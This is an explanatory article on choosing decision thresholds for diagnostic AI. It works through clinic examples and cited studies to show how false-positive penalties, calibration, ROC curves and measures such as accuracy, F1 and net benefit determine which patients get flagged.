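# False-positive penalties and decision thresholds in diagnostic AI

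## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of diagnostic error

Diagnostic AI systems use medical data, such as mammograms, chest X-rays, laboratory results and patient records, to estimate whether a person has a disease. Most produce a score, and someone, usually the manufacturer or the hospital, has to choose a threshold (also called a cut-off). The system flags every patient whose score reaches the threshold. A flag normally leads to a further step, such as a second scan, a biopsy or treatment.

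The decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive flags a person who doesn't have the disease, who then faces worry and unnecessary tests. A false negative misses a person who does. When a disease is rare, false positives can easily outnumber the cases found, so developers and buyers may penalize a system for them, either by subtracting points for each one or by capping the number they will accept. The best threshold depends on the size and form of this false-positive penalty. Under some penalties, a system scores highest when it finds almost no disease.

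### From a score to a flag

A radiologist diagnosing breast cancer may weigh roughly 20 variables, according to *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000). They include a visible mass, sand-like calcifications, a change since the last mammogram, the woman's age and any earlier biopsy. A statistical prediction rule gives each variable a weight, based on past cases with known outcomes, and combines them into one number, often an estimated probability of disease. A neural network that works directly from the image's pixels also produces a number, but it has far more weights.

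Errors occur because sick and healthy people can have the same score. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with eye pressure, which tends to be high in glaucoma. In their made-up figures, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 units and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50, so any reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A threshold of 30 flags some eyes with glaucoma and some normal eyes, and lowering it flags more of both.

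Suppose a clinic tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The scores of the 9,900 healthy people follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of the 100 diseased people follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A healthy person has only about a 1 in 44 chance of scoring 2.0 or more, but with 9,900 healthy people, about 225 will score that high.

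### The two-by-two table

Suppose the clinic sets its threshold at 1.0. Comparing the flags with the truth, which in practice means a biopsy or years of follow-up, sorts everybody into four groups:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 (true positives) | 1,571 (false positives) | 1,655 |
| Not flagged | 16 (false negatives) | 8,329 (true negatives) | 8,345 |
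| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Clinic at threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, written π | People with the disease ÷ everyone tested | 1% |
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ everyone tested | 84.1% |
| Sensitivity | Flagged people with the disease ÷ all people with the disease | 84.1% |
| Specificity | Unflagged healthy people ÷ all healthy people | 84.1% |
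| False-positive rate | One minus specificity | 15.9% |
| Positive predictive value | Flagged people with the disease ÷ all flagged people | 5.1% |

(That three of the values coincide is an accident of putting the threshold exactly halfway between the two bells.)

Sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true condition, which nobody knows at the moment of testing. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is closer to what a doctor wants to know, but it depends heavily on prevalence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives real figures for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of them with a malignant tumour, a threshold of 10% probability produced 414 true positives, 164 false positives,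 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives. The specificity was 64%, much lower than the clinic's. Yet 72% of the flagged women had cancer, against 5% of the people the clinic flags, because nearly half of the women in the ADNEX data had a malignant tumour.

When a condition is rare, many of a model's positive flags may be wrong even if its specificity is high. *Optimizing Decision Boundaries*, an online tutorial on laboratory data, reports a model with 99.6% specificity and 79.3% sensitivity whose positive flags were right only 54.7% of the time. The reference labels came from a second model, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as evidence of the model's quality. Bujang (2026), in *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)*, notes that screening programmes for rare conditions often aim for very high specificity, sometimes above 99%, to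 limit false positives.

### Why accuracy misleads when disease is rare

Accuracy looks like the natural summary of the table. The trouble with it is old and well known. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, pointed out that if 5% of patients have a disease, a physician who blindly declares everyone healthy will be right 95% of the time. The clinic has a prevalence of 1%, so there the same trick does better still:

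| Setting | Cases found | Cases missed | False positives | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1.0 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 5.1% | 84.13% |
| Threshold 2.0 | 50 | 50 | 225 | 18.2% | 97.25% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | undefined | 99.00% |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, accuracy rises by almost 15 percentage points while the number of cases found falls from 84 to zero. The never-flag rule in the last row needs no scanner or software, and it is more accurate than both working thresholds.

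A formula that Metz derives explains why:

accuracy = sensitivity × π + specificity × (1 − π)

When prevalence (π) is 1%, specificity has 99 times the weight of sensitivity in accuracy. Among 10,000 people, raising specificity by one percentage point prevents 99 false positives, while raising sensitivity by one point finds one more patient. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 misses 34 more cases but removes 1,346 false positives. Accuracy therefore rises, because it counts a missed case and a false positive equally.

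Whether the clinic is worse off at 2.0 depends on the cost ratio, which is the number of false positives considered as bad as one missed case. The move to 2.0 spares about 39 healthy people for each extra case missed. That would be a terrible trade if the disease were deadly and the treatment harmless, but it might be sensible if the disease were slow and the biopsy dangerous. Accuracy can't show whether the trade is worthwhile because it counts every error the same. Going from 2.0 to flagging nobody is easier to judge, because the clinic would miss every case it still catches at 2.0 in order to spare 225 people. Accuracy would still rise.

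Two tests can also have the same accuracy on the same population but make different errors. In a hypothetical example from Metz, 200 of 1,200 patients have a disease. Test A finds 140 of them but gives 100 false positives, while Test B finds 80 and gives 40 false positives. Both are right in 1,040 cases, or 87%. A doctor more worried about missed cases would want A, and one more worried about needless surgery might well prefer B.

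### The ROC curve

B may be the same test as A with a stricter threshold, so it is too early to conclude that they differ in quality. To find out, one has to vary the threshold and record the results at each setting.

Metz shows the procedure with a simulated reader who rates 50 diseased and 60 healthy cases on a scale from 1 (almost definitely healthy) to 5 (almost definitely diseased). Counting only the 5s as positive gives a sensitivity of 44% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If the 4s count as well, the pair becomes 68% and 5%. Adding the 3s gives 78% and 18%, and adding the 2s gives 90% and 50%. Each pair is an operating point. Plotting sensitivity upwards and the false-positive rate to the right, and joining the points, gives the ROC curve. (The letters stand for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from electronic signal detection.)

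Every ROC curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the system flags nobody, to the top right corner, where it flags everyone. A useless test follows the straight diagonal between them, and a good one bows towards the top left. The clinic's curve passes through a false-positive rate of 2.3% with a sensitivity of 50% (threshold 2.0) and then through 15.9% with 84.1% (threshold 1.0). If the clinic lowered the threshold to 0, it would find 98 cases and flag half of all the healthy people. The number of false positives for each additional case rises steeply as the threshold falls. It is 4.5 for each of the first 50 cases, about 39 for each of the next 34, and about 250 for each of the 14 after that.

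The usual summary of the whole curve is the area under it, or AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. It has a handy interpretation: pick one diseased and one healthy person at random, and the AUC is the probability that the diseased person has the higher score. For two normal distributions Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, give the formula

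AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the diseased scores, μ₀ and σ₀ those of the healthy scores, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For the clinic this is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92. ADNEX scored 0.91 on its 894 women. So two systems with practically the same AUC can differ as much as these do in what a flag means to the patient, 72% against 5%. The AUC also leaves open which threshold to use.

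The curve does not change with prevalence, because each axis is a rate within one group, the sick or the healthy. Metz cautions that the curve may still depend on which sick people are in the sample, which matters for any comparison between hospitals. If early disease is harder to detect than advanced disease, a sample full of advanced cases will produce a flattering curve.

### Calibration

ROC curves use only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUC, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to have a risk below 1%. The accuracy of the probabilities themselves is a separate property, called calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the disease.

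The clinic's raw scores are not probabilities, but one can convert them. A score of 2.0 is about 7.4 times as common among the diseased as among the healthy, going by the heights of the two bells at that point. There is one diseased person to every 99 healthy ones, so the odds of disease at that score are 7.4 to 99, or a probability of about 7%. A calibrated system would report 7% there. (The 18.2% in the table above is higher because it covers everyone at 2.0 or beyond, including people with much higher scores.)

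Poor calibration matters whenever a threshold is stated as a probability. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that researchers had compared on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. With the customary threshold of 20% risk, however, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Despite its slightly better AUC, NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so patients it scored at 20% had a lower actual risk. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that appraisals of machine-learning models across medicine have repeatedly found calibration to be the measure developers most often omit.

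ADNEX was itself somewhat miscalibrated in the 894 women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected this and kept the threshold at 10%, sensitivity rose, but specificity and accuracy fell. The correction put more women above the threshold without changing how they ranked by risk.

### Moving along the curve and lifting it

Diagnostic performance can therefore change in two quite different ways, and Swets and colleagues build their whole account on keeping them apart. One is to move along the curve. The scores rank patients as they did before, and a new threshold exchanges missed cases for false positives or the reverse. The other is to lift the curve, through a sharper image, a better model or more informative data, so that the scores of sick and healthy people overlap less. Then the system can find more cases at the same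 false-positive rate. (Swets and colleagues reserve the word "accuracy" for the height of the curve, which is not the share of correct decisions defined above.)

Moving along a curve can help patients. Metz advises operating near the bottom left when a disease is very rare or when a false positive leads to risky surgery, and higher up when finding cases matters most. A hospital that resets a badly chosen threshold may do more good than one that buys a slightly better model. But the new threshold doesn't make the model better at telling the sick from the healthy, and a report of fewer false positives doesn't by itself show whether the model improved or only the threshold changed.

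A single pair of before-and-after figures usually won't show whether a test has improved or only its threshold has changed. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a strict threshold for mammograms gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, while a lenient one gives 95% and 50%. They write that one cannot tell the two explanations apart without the ROC curve. If we assume that scores for patients with and without cancer follow normal distributions of equal width, the first pair of figures implies that the distributions are 1.68 standard deviations apart and the second implies 1.64, so both pairs lie on nearly the same curve. Real scores may not fit that assumption. The curves of two tests can also cross, in which case neither test is better throughout and comparing their AUCs may mislead.

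In the clinic example, accuracy barely distinguishes raising the threshold from improving the scanner. At threshold 1.0, the clinic finds 84 cases with 1,571 false positives, and its accuracy is 84.13%. Raising the threshold to 2.0 increases accuracy to 97.25% but reduces the number of cases found to 50. If the clinic also buys a better scanner, which raises the mean score of diseased patients from 2 to 3 and leaves healthy patients' scores unchanged, it finds 84 cases at threshold 2.0 with 225 false positives. That is as many cases as at the start with a seventh of the false positives, and the AUC rises from 0.92 to 0.98. Yet accuracy is 97.59%, only a third of a percentage point higher than with the old scanner at the same threshold, and still lower than if the clinic flagged nobody.

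## How a false-positive penalty sets the threshold

Accuracy weights missed cases and false positives equally. A clinic that chooses its own weights for the two errors can calculate its threshold from them. Any penalty for false positives is such a weight, even if whoever chose it only wanted fewer alarms.

### What a false positive costs

The harm from a false positive depends on what the flag leads to. After a mammogram, a false positive may lead to another scan or a biopsy. On a hospital ward, it sets off an alarm that calls a nurse to a patient who is fine, and staff who have answered many such alarms may start to ignore them. Surgery carries greater risks. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) puts the risk of a complication, such as a blood clot, bowel obstruction or heart attack, at 5% when surgeons remove an ovarian tumour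 that turns out to be benign. The paper also notes that where waiting lists for specialists are long, false positives delay treatment for patients who need it.

A missed ovarian cancer is far worse than a false positive. In a worked example, Wynants and colleagues estimate the risk of death or severe illness at 95% for women whose cancer is missed and 15% for women whose cancer the model finds. They warn that reliable figures on costs and benefits are rarely available.

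### The break-even probability

Take a patient whose probability of disease is p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a missed case. Flagging this patient is a mistake only if they are healthy, which has probability 1 − p. Not flagging is a mistake only if they have the disease. The expected costs are therefore:

flag: (1 − p) × C_FP

do not flag: p × C_FN

When p is close to zero, flagging costs more. As p rises, the expected cost of flagging falls and that of not flagging grows. If t is the probability at which they meet, then

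(1 − t) × C_FP = t × C_FN

C_FP = t × (C_FP + C_FN)

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Flagging everyone whose probability of disease, p, is at least the break-even probability, t, minimizes the expected penalty. Only the ratio of the false-positive penalty to the missed-case penalty matters, because t / (1 − t) = C_FP / C_FN. If a missed case is as bad as 20 false positives, t is 1/21, or 4.8%. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because a correct p already takes it into account.

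C_FN here means the extra harm of missing a case compared with finding it. In the ovarian example that is 95 − 15 = 80, so Wynants and colleagues arrive at a threshold of 5 / (5 + 80), or 6%. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021), a blog post from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, does the same sum for prostate biopsies. It values each outcome on a scale where 1 is the best: 1 for a healthy man who has no biopsy, 0.95 for a healthy man who has one, 0.8 for a man whose dangerous cancer the biopsy finds, and 0.35 for a man whose cancer goes unfound. A needless biopsy loses 0.05 and a missed cancer loses 0.45, nine times as much, which makes the threshold 10%. (The post prints its fraction upside down, as a reader pointed out underneath, and taken literally that would give 90%. Its answer is right.)

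In the clinic, at a score of s, the bell curve for diseased patients is e^(2s − 2) times as high as the curve for healthy patients. Dividing that ratio by 99, the number of healthy patients for each diseased one, gives the odds of disease. If a missed case and a false positive are equally bad, t is 50%, so the odds must reach 1, which happens at a score of 3.30. At that threshold, the clinic finds about 10 of its 100 cases, with 5 false positives. If a missed case is as bad as 20 false positives, the odds need to reach only 1/20, and the threshold drops to 1.80. The clinic then finds 58 cases, with 356 false positives.

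Suppose a developer starts from accuracy, which already deducts one point for every error, and subtracts another point for each false positive. A false positive now loses two points and a missed case one, so t rises to 2/3. The clinic's threshold rises to 3.64, where it finds 5 cases with 1 false positive. This seemingly modest penalty halves the number of cases found because it makes a needless biopsy count as twice as bad as a missed disease.

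### The same rule on the ROC curve

The rule can also be read off the ROC curve. Averaged over everyone tested, the expected cost per person is

C_FN × π × (1 − sensitivity) + C_FP × (1 − π) × false-positive rate

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use the same expression with the costs scaled to add up to one. Lowering the threshold a little raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. At the cheapest point the gain from the first exactly pays for the loss from the second, which happens where the slope of the ROC curve is

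slope = ((1 − π) / π) × (C_FP / C_FN)

The ROC curve is steep at the bottom left and flattens towards the top right, so a high required slope means a strict threshold. The required slope rises when the disease is rare or the penalty for false positives is high. In the clinic, equal penalties for false positives and missed cases require a slope of 99, which is nearly vertical and occurs close to the corner where the system flags nobody. If a missed case is penalized 20 times as heavily as a false positive, the required slope falls to 4.95.

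Raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point flags 99 more healthy people. With a slope of 4.95, it also finds 4.95 more patients, or one for every 20 false positives. The clinic should keep lowering its threshold as long as finding the next case adds fewer than 20 false positives, and at 1.80 it has reached that limit. The average is much lower, about 6 false positives for each case found, so a buyer who looked only at the average might think the threshold could go lower.

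The slope rule and the break-even probability always agree when the probabilities are correct, because the slope of the ROC curve at any threshold equals the height of the diseased group's bell curve divided by the height of the healthy group's at that threshold. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of disease in the tested population gives the odds of disease for a patient who scores exactly at the threshold. A hard cap on the false-positive rate fixes a point on the ROC curve's horizontal axis regardless of the slope there, so it doesn't weigh false positives against missed cases.

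### Net benefit

Once a clinic has chosen t, it can score any set of flags with a measure that uses the same prices:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of people tested. The weight t / (1 − t) is the cost of a false positive expressed in missed cases. With a cost ratio of 20, each false positive cancels a twentieth of a true positive, so at threshold 1.80 the clinic has

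net benefit = 58/10,000 − (356/10,000) × (1/20) = 0.0058 − 0.0018 = 0.0040

That is as good as finding 40 cases among the 10,000 people without any false positives. A perfect test would score 0.01, the prevalence.

| Threshold | Cases found | False positives | Accuracy | Net benefit (cost ratio 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 100 | 9,900 | 1.00% | −0.0395 |
| 1.00 | 84 | 1,571 | 84.13% | 0.0005 |
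| 1.80 | 58 | 356 | 96.02% | 0.0040 |
| 2.00 | 50 | 225 | 97.25% | 0.0039 |
| 3.30 | 10 | 5 | 99.05% | 0.0010 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 99.00% | 0 |

Accuracy peaks at a threshold of 3.30, where the clinic misses nine cases in ten. Net benefit peaks at 1.80 and is zero for a rule that never flags anyone. It is only slightly lower at 2.00 than at 1.80, so a clinic that gets the cost ratio slightly wrong loses little net benefit.

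Flores and colleagues show that when the costs of a false positive and a false negative add up to one, net benefit equals the prevalence minus the ratio of expected cost to 1 − t. For any given t, the set of flags with the highest net benefit therefore also has the lowest expected cost. The advantages of net benefit are that people can interpret it and that it requires only a threshold, not a list of utilities.

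A decision curve plots net benefit against t. Each value of t does two jobs, as the cut-off for flagging and as the source of the weight on false positives. The plot usually carries two reference lines, one for flagging nobody, which is always zero, and one for flagging everybody, which is

π − (1 − π) × t / (1 − t)

and reaches zero when t equals the prevalence. A model that falls below either line at some t does harm there, because the hospital would do better without it. In the prostate example, one of the two models compared, the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial risk calculator, had a reasonable AUC of 0.735 but underestimated risk at low thresholds. For much of the range its net benefit was lower than that of simply giving every man a biopsy.

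ADNEX, the ovarian model, does better, though by less than one might expect from its AUC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues report a net benefit of 0.44 at a threshold of 10%. Applying the formula to their counts gives 0.443 for the model and 0.428 for treating all 894 women as high risk. Treating everyone as high risk is already a fairly good policy here because nearly half of the women had cancer and a 10% threshold gives one missed cancer the same weight as nine false positives.

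The cut-off and the weight have to match, as an example in the Memorial Sloan Kettering post shows. The utilities in the example imply a threshold of 10%. At a cut-off of 25%, the decision curve ranks the miscalibrated calculator above a biopsy for every man, while the utilities give the opposite ranking. The curve's ranking is correct for someone whose utilities imply a threshold of 25% instead of 10%.

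### The costs hidden in common measures

Most performance measures do not require a cost ratio, but choosing a threshold to maximise one of these measures implies a ratio, which the slope rule can be used to calculate.

Accuracy penalizes false positives and false negatives equally. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may kill and needless treatment may cause erectile dysfunction. Flores and colleagues point out that using accuracy there means treating the dysfunction as half as bad as death. They also used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences by evaluation measure. Accuracy appeared in more than half of the papers at two of the conferences. At the third, which is about health, the AUC was the most common measure.

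Medical researchers often choose thresholds by maximising Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so its best threshold lies where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. Putting 1 into the slope rule gives a cost ratio of (1 − π) / π and a break-even probability equal to the prevalence. In the clinic, a missed case then counts as much as 99 false positives, and the threshold is 1.00. At a hospital where 10% of patients had the same disease, a missed case would count as much as only 9 false positives because the disease is more common there, even though the harm to the patient would be the same.

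The F1 score is popular for rare conditions because it ignores the mass of true negatives that inflates accuracy. It combines positive predictive value and sensitivity as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where FN is the number of missed cases. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that with calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. The clinic's best F1 is 0.32, so t is 0.16 and a missed case counts for about 5 false positives.

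This makes the implied cost ratio depend on the model's quality. If the clinic buys the better scanner from the earlier example, its best F1 rises to 0.63 and t to 0.32. A missed case then counts for only about 2 false positives, though the disease and the biopsy haven't changed. Lipton and colleagues show that flagging everyone maximises F1 when the model is completely uninformative. With the same model and a rare disease, accuracy is highest when no one is flagged.

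| What the clinic maximises | False positives per missed case | Break-even probability | Threshold | Cases found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 50% | 3.30 | 10 | 5 |
| F1 | about 5 | 16% | 2.47 | 32 | 67 |
| Net benefit, cost ratio 20 | 20 | 4.8% | 1.80 | 58 | 356 |
| Youden's index | 99 | 1% | 1.00 | 84 | 1,571 |

All four rows describe the same scanner, patients and ROC curve, so someone who reports only "the optimal threshold" could mean any of the four.

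### Proper and improper measures

A hidden cost ratio also causes problems when people use such a measure to compare models. Van Calster and colleagues applied two tests to 32 performance measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025).

One test of a measure is whether it is proper, meaning that no model can score better on average than one that reports the correct probability for every patient. A strictly proper measure gives every other model a worse average score, while a semi-proper one allows ties. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), is strictly proper, and lower is better. For a patient whose true risk is 40%, reporting 0.40 gives an expected score of 0.24, while reporting 0.23 gives 0.27. The AUC is semi-proper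 because it uses only the ranking of patients. Net benefit is also semi-proper because it depends only on which side of the threshold each patient falls.

To pass the other test, a measure must either describe only a model's statistical performance or judge decisions by properly weighing their consequences. Seventeen measures passed both tests, fourteen passed one, and only F1 passed neither. F1 is improper because a wrong model can have a better F1 than the correct one at a fixed clinical threshold. Because it ignores true negatives, F1 also mixes statistical performance with a judgment of usefulness, but without a defensible way to weigh the consequences of errors. Swapping the labels "diseased" and "healthy" also changes its value.

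Accuracy, Youden's index and the other classification measures failed the first test at most thresholds that a doctor would want to use. Under the break-even rule, a threshold of 10% means that a missed case is as bad as nine false positives. Accuracy still weights both errors equally, so a model can gain accuracy by reporting wrong probabilities that keep patients with a risk between 10% and 50% below the threshold. Accuracy is semi-proper when the threshold is 50%, and Youden's index when the threshold equals the prevalence, because the measure's weights for the two errors then match those implied by the threshold.

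A simulation by Van Calster and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, with a prevalence of 30%, and compared the true model with ten distorted versions of it at a decision threshold of 10%. One version divided every probability below 50% by ten and pushed the rest towards 100%.

| Model | AUC | Accuracy | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
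| Correct probabilities | 0.746 | 40.8% | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| Distorted around 50% | 0.746 | 73.7% | 0.437 | 0.096 |
| Distorted around the prevalence | 0.746 | 67.8% | 0.563 | 0.183 |

The distorted models rank patients exactly as the true model does. The model that is worst for patients has by far the highest accuracy of the three. The same thing happened with real data when Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, while net benefit hardly changed.

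Their account is mistaken on one detail, listing F1 among the measures that are semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence. Lipton and colleagues give the general result, which is that F1 is highest when the threshold is half the best F1. In the simulation that threshold is about 0.28, which happens to be close to the prevalence of 0.30, so the simulation seems to support the mistaken claim. In the clinic, a threshold at the prevalence gives an F1 of only 0.10, less than a third of the best value.

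In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, the statistician Frank Harrell also criticizes accuracy because it changes in jumps. In a sample of N patients, moving one patient's probability from just below the threshold to just above it changes accuracy by 1/N, while a large change that stays on one side has no effect. Developers who select features by accuracy can therefore choose the wrong features and give them the wrong weights.

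### Why the probabilities have to be right

The break-even rule works only if the model is calibrated, however well the clinic has chosen t.

*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) gives a small example about osteoarthritis of the knee. A missed case carries a penalty of 2 and a false positive a penalty of 1, so the threshold t is 1/3. The patients fall into three equal groups with true risks of 15%, 40% and 75%. The rule flags the upper two groups, and the expected penalty is 0.383 per patient.

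Now suppose the model is overconfident and pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. In this example, it multiplies the log-odds by three. It gives the middle group a probability of 0.23 instead of 0.40, which is below the threshold of 1/3, so the clinic no longer flags these patients. Among 100 of them, flagging would have produced 60 false positives and a total penalty of 60, while not flagging misses 40 cases and brings a total penalty of 80. The average penalty per patient across all three groups rises from 0.383 to 0.450, the same as if the clinic had ignored the penalties and used a threshold of 50%.

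The overconfident model still ranks the three groups correctly, and its AUC is unchanged. The clinic can either recalibrate the model so that it outputs 0.40 again, or keep the model as it is and lower the cut-off on its distorted scale, in this case to 1/9. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the two approaches are equivalent. Both require data on which patients turned out to have the disease.

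Wynants and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen because it had the lowest total penalty in one sample may not be the best in the next, especially when the samples are small. With ADNEX, for example, counting a missed cancer as nine false positives gives a break-even probability of 10%. But the cut-off with the lowest total penalty in the 894 women was 6% on the model's original scale and 15% after recalibration. Both cut-offs give the same operating point, because recalibration raised probabilities that were too low without changing their ranking. The remaining gap between 15% and 10% may well be chance.

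### Who sets the cost ratio, and when

Researchers agree that data alone can't determine the right threshold, but they disagree about whether anyone should set it before a patient arrives.

Wynants and colleagues argue that the threshold isn't part of the model. They recommend that developers ask clinicians for the most false positives they would accept to find one true case, choose reasonable upper and lower bounds, and test the model across that range. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of 5% to 40% for ADNEX, or from 19 false positives per true positive down to 1.5. Official bodies also differ. Wynants and colleagues note that American heart associations lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment of cardiovascular disease in 2013, and that another national task force later raised it.

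If the clinic's doctors thought a missed case was as bad as somewhere between 10 and 40 false positives, the threshold could lie anywhere between 2.15 and 1.45. At 2.15 the clinic finds 44 cases with 158 false positives, and at 1.45 it finds 71 with 724. The clinic can use a range to check whether a model is useful for every reasonable weighting of missed cases against false positives, but it still has to pick a single value before it can use the system.

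Researchers also disagree about how to summarise performance over a range of thresholds. The Brier score equals the expected cost averaged with equal weight over all values of t from 0 to 1, provided that users always set the threshold at t. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that this average includes cost ratios no clinician would accept, and they recommended net benefit at specific thresholds. Flores and colleagues accept the objection and propose a restricted Brier score that averages only over a plausible interval, such as 5% to 20%. That seems a fair reply, although a single average can hide, as a decision curve would not, that a model does well at one end of the interval and badly at the other.

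Harrell rejects fixed thresholds. In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), he argues that a system which outputs "positive" or "negative" makes the decision for people without accounting for how bad each kind of error would be for them. A weather forecast, for example, should give the chance of rain and let each person decide whether to carry an umbrella. Any necessary yes-or-no classification should happen at the point of care, when the doctor and patient know what matters to them. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018), a guest post on Harrell's blog, adds that a paper's author does not have "the real utilities for patients".

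Harrell argues that doctors often don't have to make a yes-or-no decision, or can delay it by ordering another test or by starting a drug at a low dose and reassessing. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) turns this into a rule that doctors should order the next test only if it reduces the expected loss from errors by more than the test costs. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false positive, a patient at the threshold probability has an expected loss of about 0.95 false positives whether flagged or not, and that is the most another test could save. For a patient with a 1% probability of disease, the most it could save is 0.2. Patients near the threshold therefore have the most to gain from another test, but a yes-or-no flag doesn't show which patients those are.

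Wynants and colleagues accept much of Harrell's argument. They recommend giving the probability itself when there is time to discuss it, for instance with couples who are having trouble conceiving. But in emergency medicine, where there is little time to deliberate, they think fixed risk groups tied to a recommended action make decisions easier. Limited capacity can also determine the threshold, whatever the cost ratio. For example, a hospital with only 50 biopsy appointments can offer them to the 50 patients at highest risk.

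Harrell's case is strongest when someone who can ask the patient decides how to act on the score. It is weaker for software that sorts thousands of scans overnight, because no one will look at most of the probabilities and a cut-off has to be set beforehand. A hospital can still change that cut-off easily if the model reports calibrated probabilities, but this is harder if the developer has built the false-positive penalty into the scores. So whether or not the cut-off is set in advance, the penalty belongs in a separate step after the model has made its estimate.

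## Why the best operating point can sit at an edge

When the clinic doubles its penalty for false positives, its best threshold rises by about 0.35, whatever it was before. The system flags fewer people each time, but it still flags some at any finite penalty. Other systems may flag exactly the same people while the penalty grows tenfold, then flag nobody after one more small increase. The best operating point is at an edge like this when the scores are coarse, when a rule caps the false-positive rate, or when a hospital can follow up only a limited number of patients.

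### Coarse scores

Suppose the clinic's software stops reporting a number and sorts people into "high", "medium" and "low", with cuts close to the old thresholds of 2.0 and 1.0. In round figures, flagging only the high group gives a false-positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 50%. Flagging the high and medium groups gives 16% and 84%. The clinic can also flag nobody or everybody, so it has four options. If a missed case is as bad as r false positives, they cost:

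| Whom the clinic flags | Cases found | Cases missed | False positives | Total cost, in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100r |
| High | 50 | 50 | 198 | 50r + 198 |
| High and medium | 84 | 16 | 1,584 | 16r + 1,584 |
| Everybody | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Flagging the high group finds 50 cases but produces 198 false positives, so it is worthwhile once a missed case is as bad as about 4 false positives (198 ÷ 50). Adding the medium group finds 34 more cases but produces 1,386 more false positives, so it is worthwhile only once a missed case is as bad as about 41. For the low group, the threshold is about 520. The clinic's best policy is therefore to flag only the high group if a missed case is as bad as 4 to 41 false positives, and to flag no one if it is less bad than 4.

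Using the break-even probability leads to the same answer. About 20% of people in the high group have the disease, compared with 2.4% in the medium group and 0.2% in the low group. The clinic can't tell the members of a group apart, so it must flag all of them or none. The never-flag rule is optimal whenever the probability of disease is below the break-even point even in the high group.

Accuracy counts false positives and missed cases equally, so never flagging anyone is the most accurate rule for this software, at 99% compared with 97.5% for flagging the high group. With the full scores, the most accurate threshold still found 10 cases, but the "high" label now groups those patients with many people who are probably healthy.

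The switching points also depend on prevalence. At a prevalence of 10%, flagging the high group is worthwhile if a missed case is at least 0.36 times as bad as a false positive. At 0.1%, a missed case must be at least 40 times as bad. If it is 20 times as bad, the same software should flag people in a town with 10% prevalence but no one in a town with 0.1%.

The jumps come from the geometry of the ROC plot. Expected cost is a weighted sum of the two error rates, so operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with the required slope from the slope rule. Points with a lower expected cost lie on parallel lines further towards the top left. The best option is the last available point the line touches as it slides in that direction. This point is a corner of the available points' convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. If two corners tie,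 the line touches the whole side between them. For the clinic's software, the upper sides of the hull have slopes of 25, 2.4 and 0.19. Changing the penalty tilts the line, but the best point stays at the same corner until the line is parallel to one of these sides.

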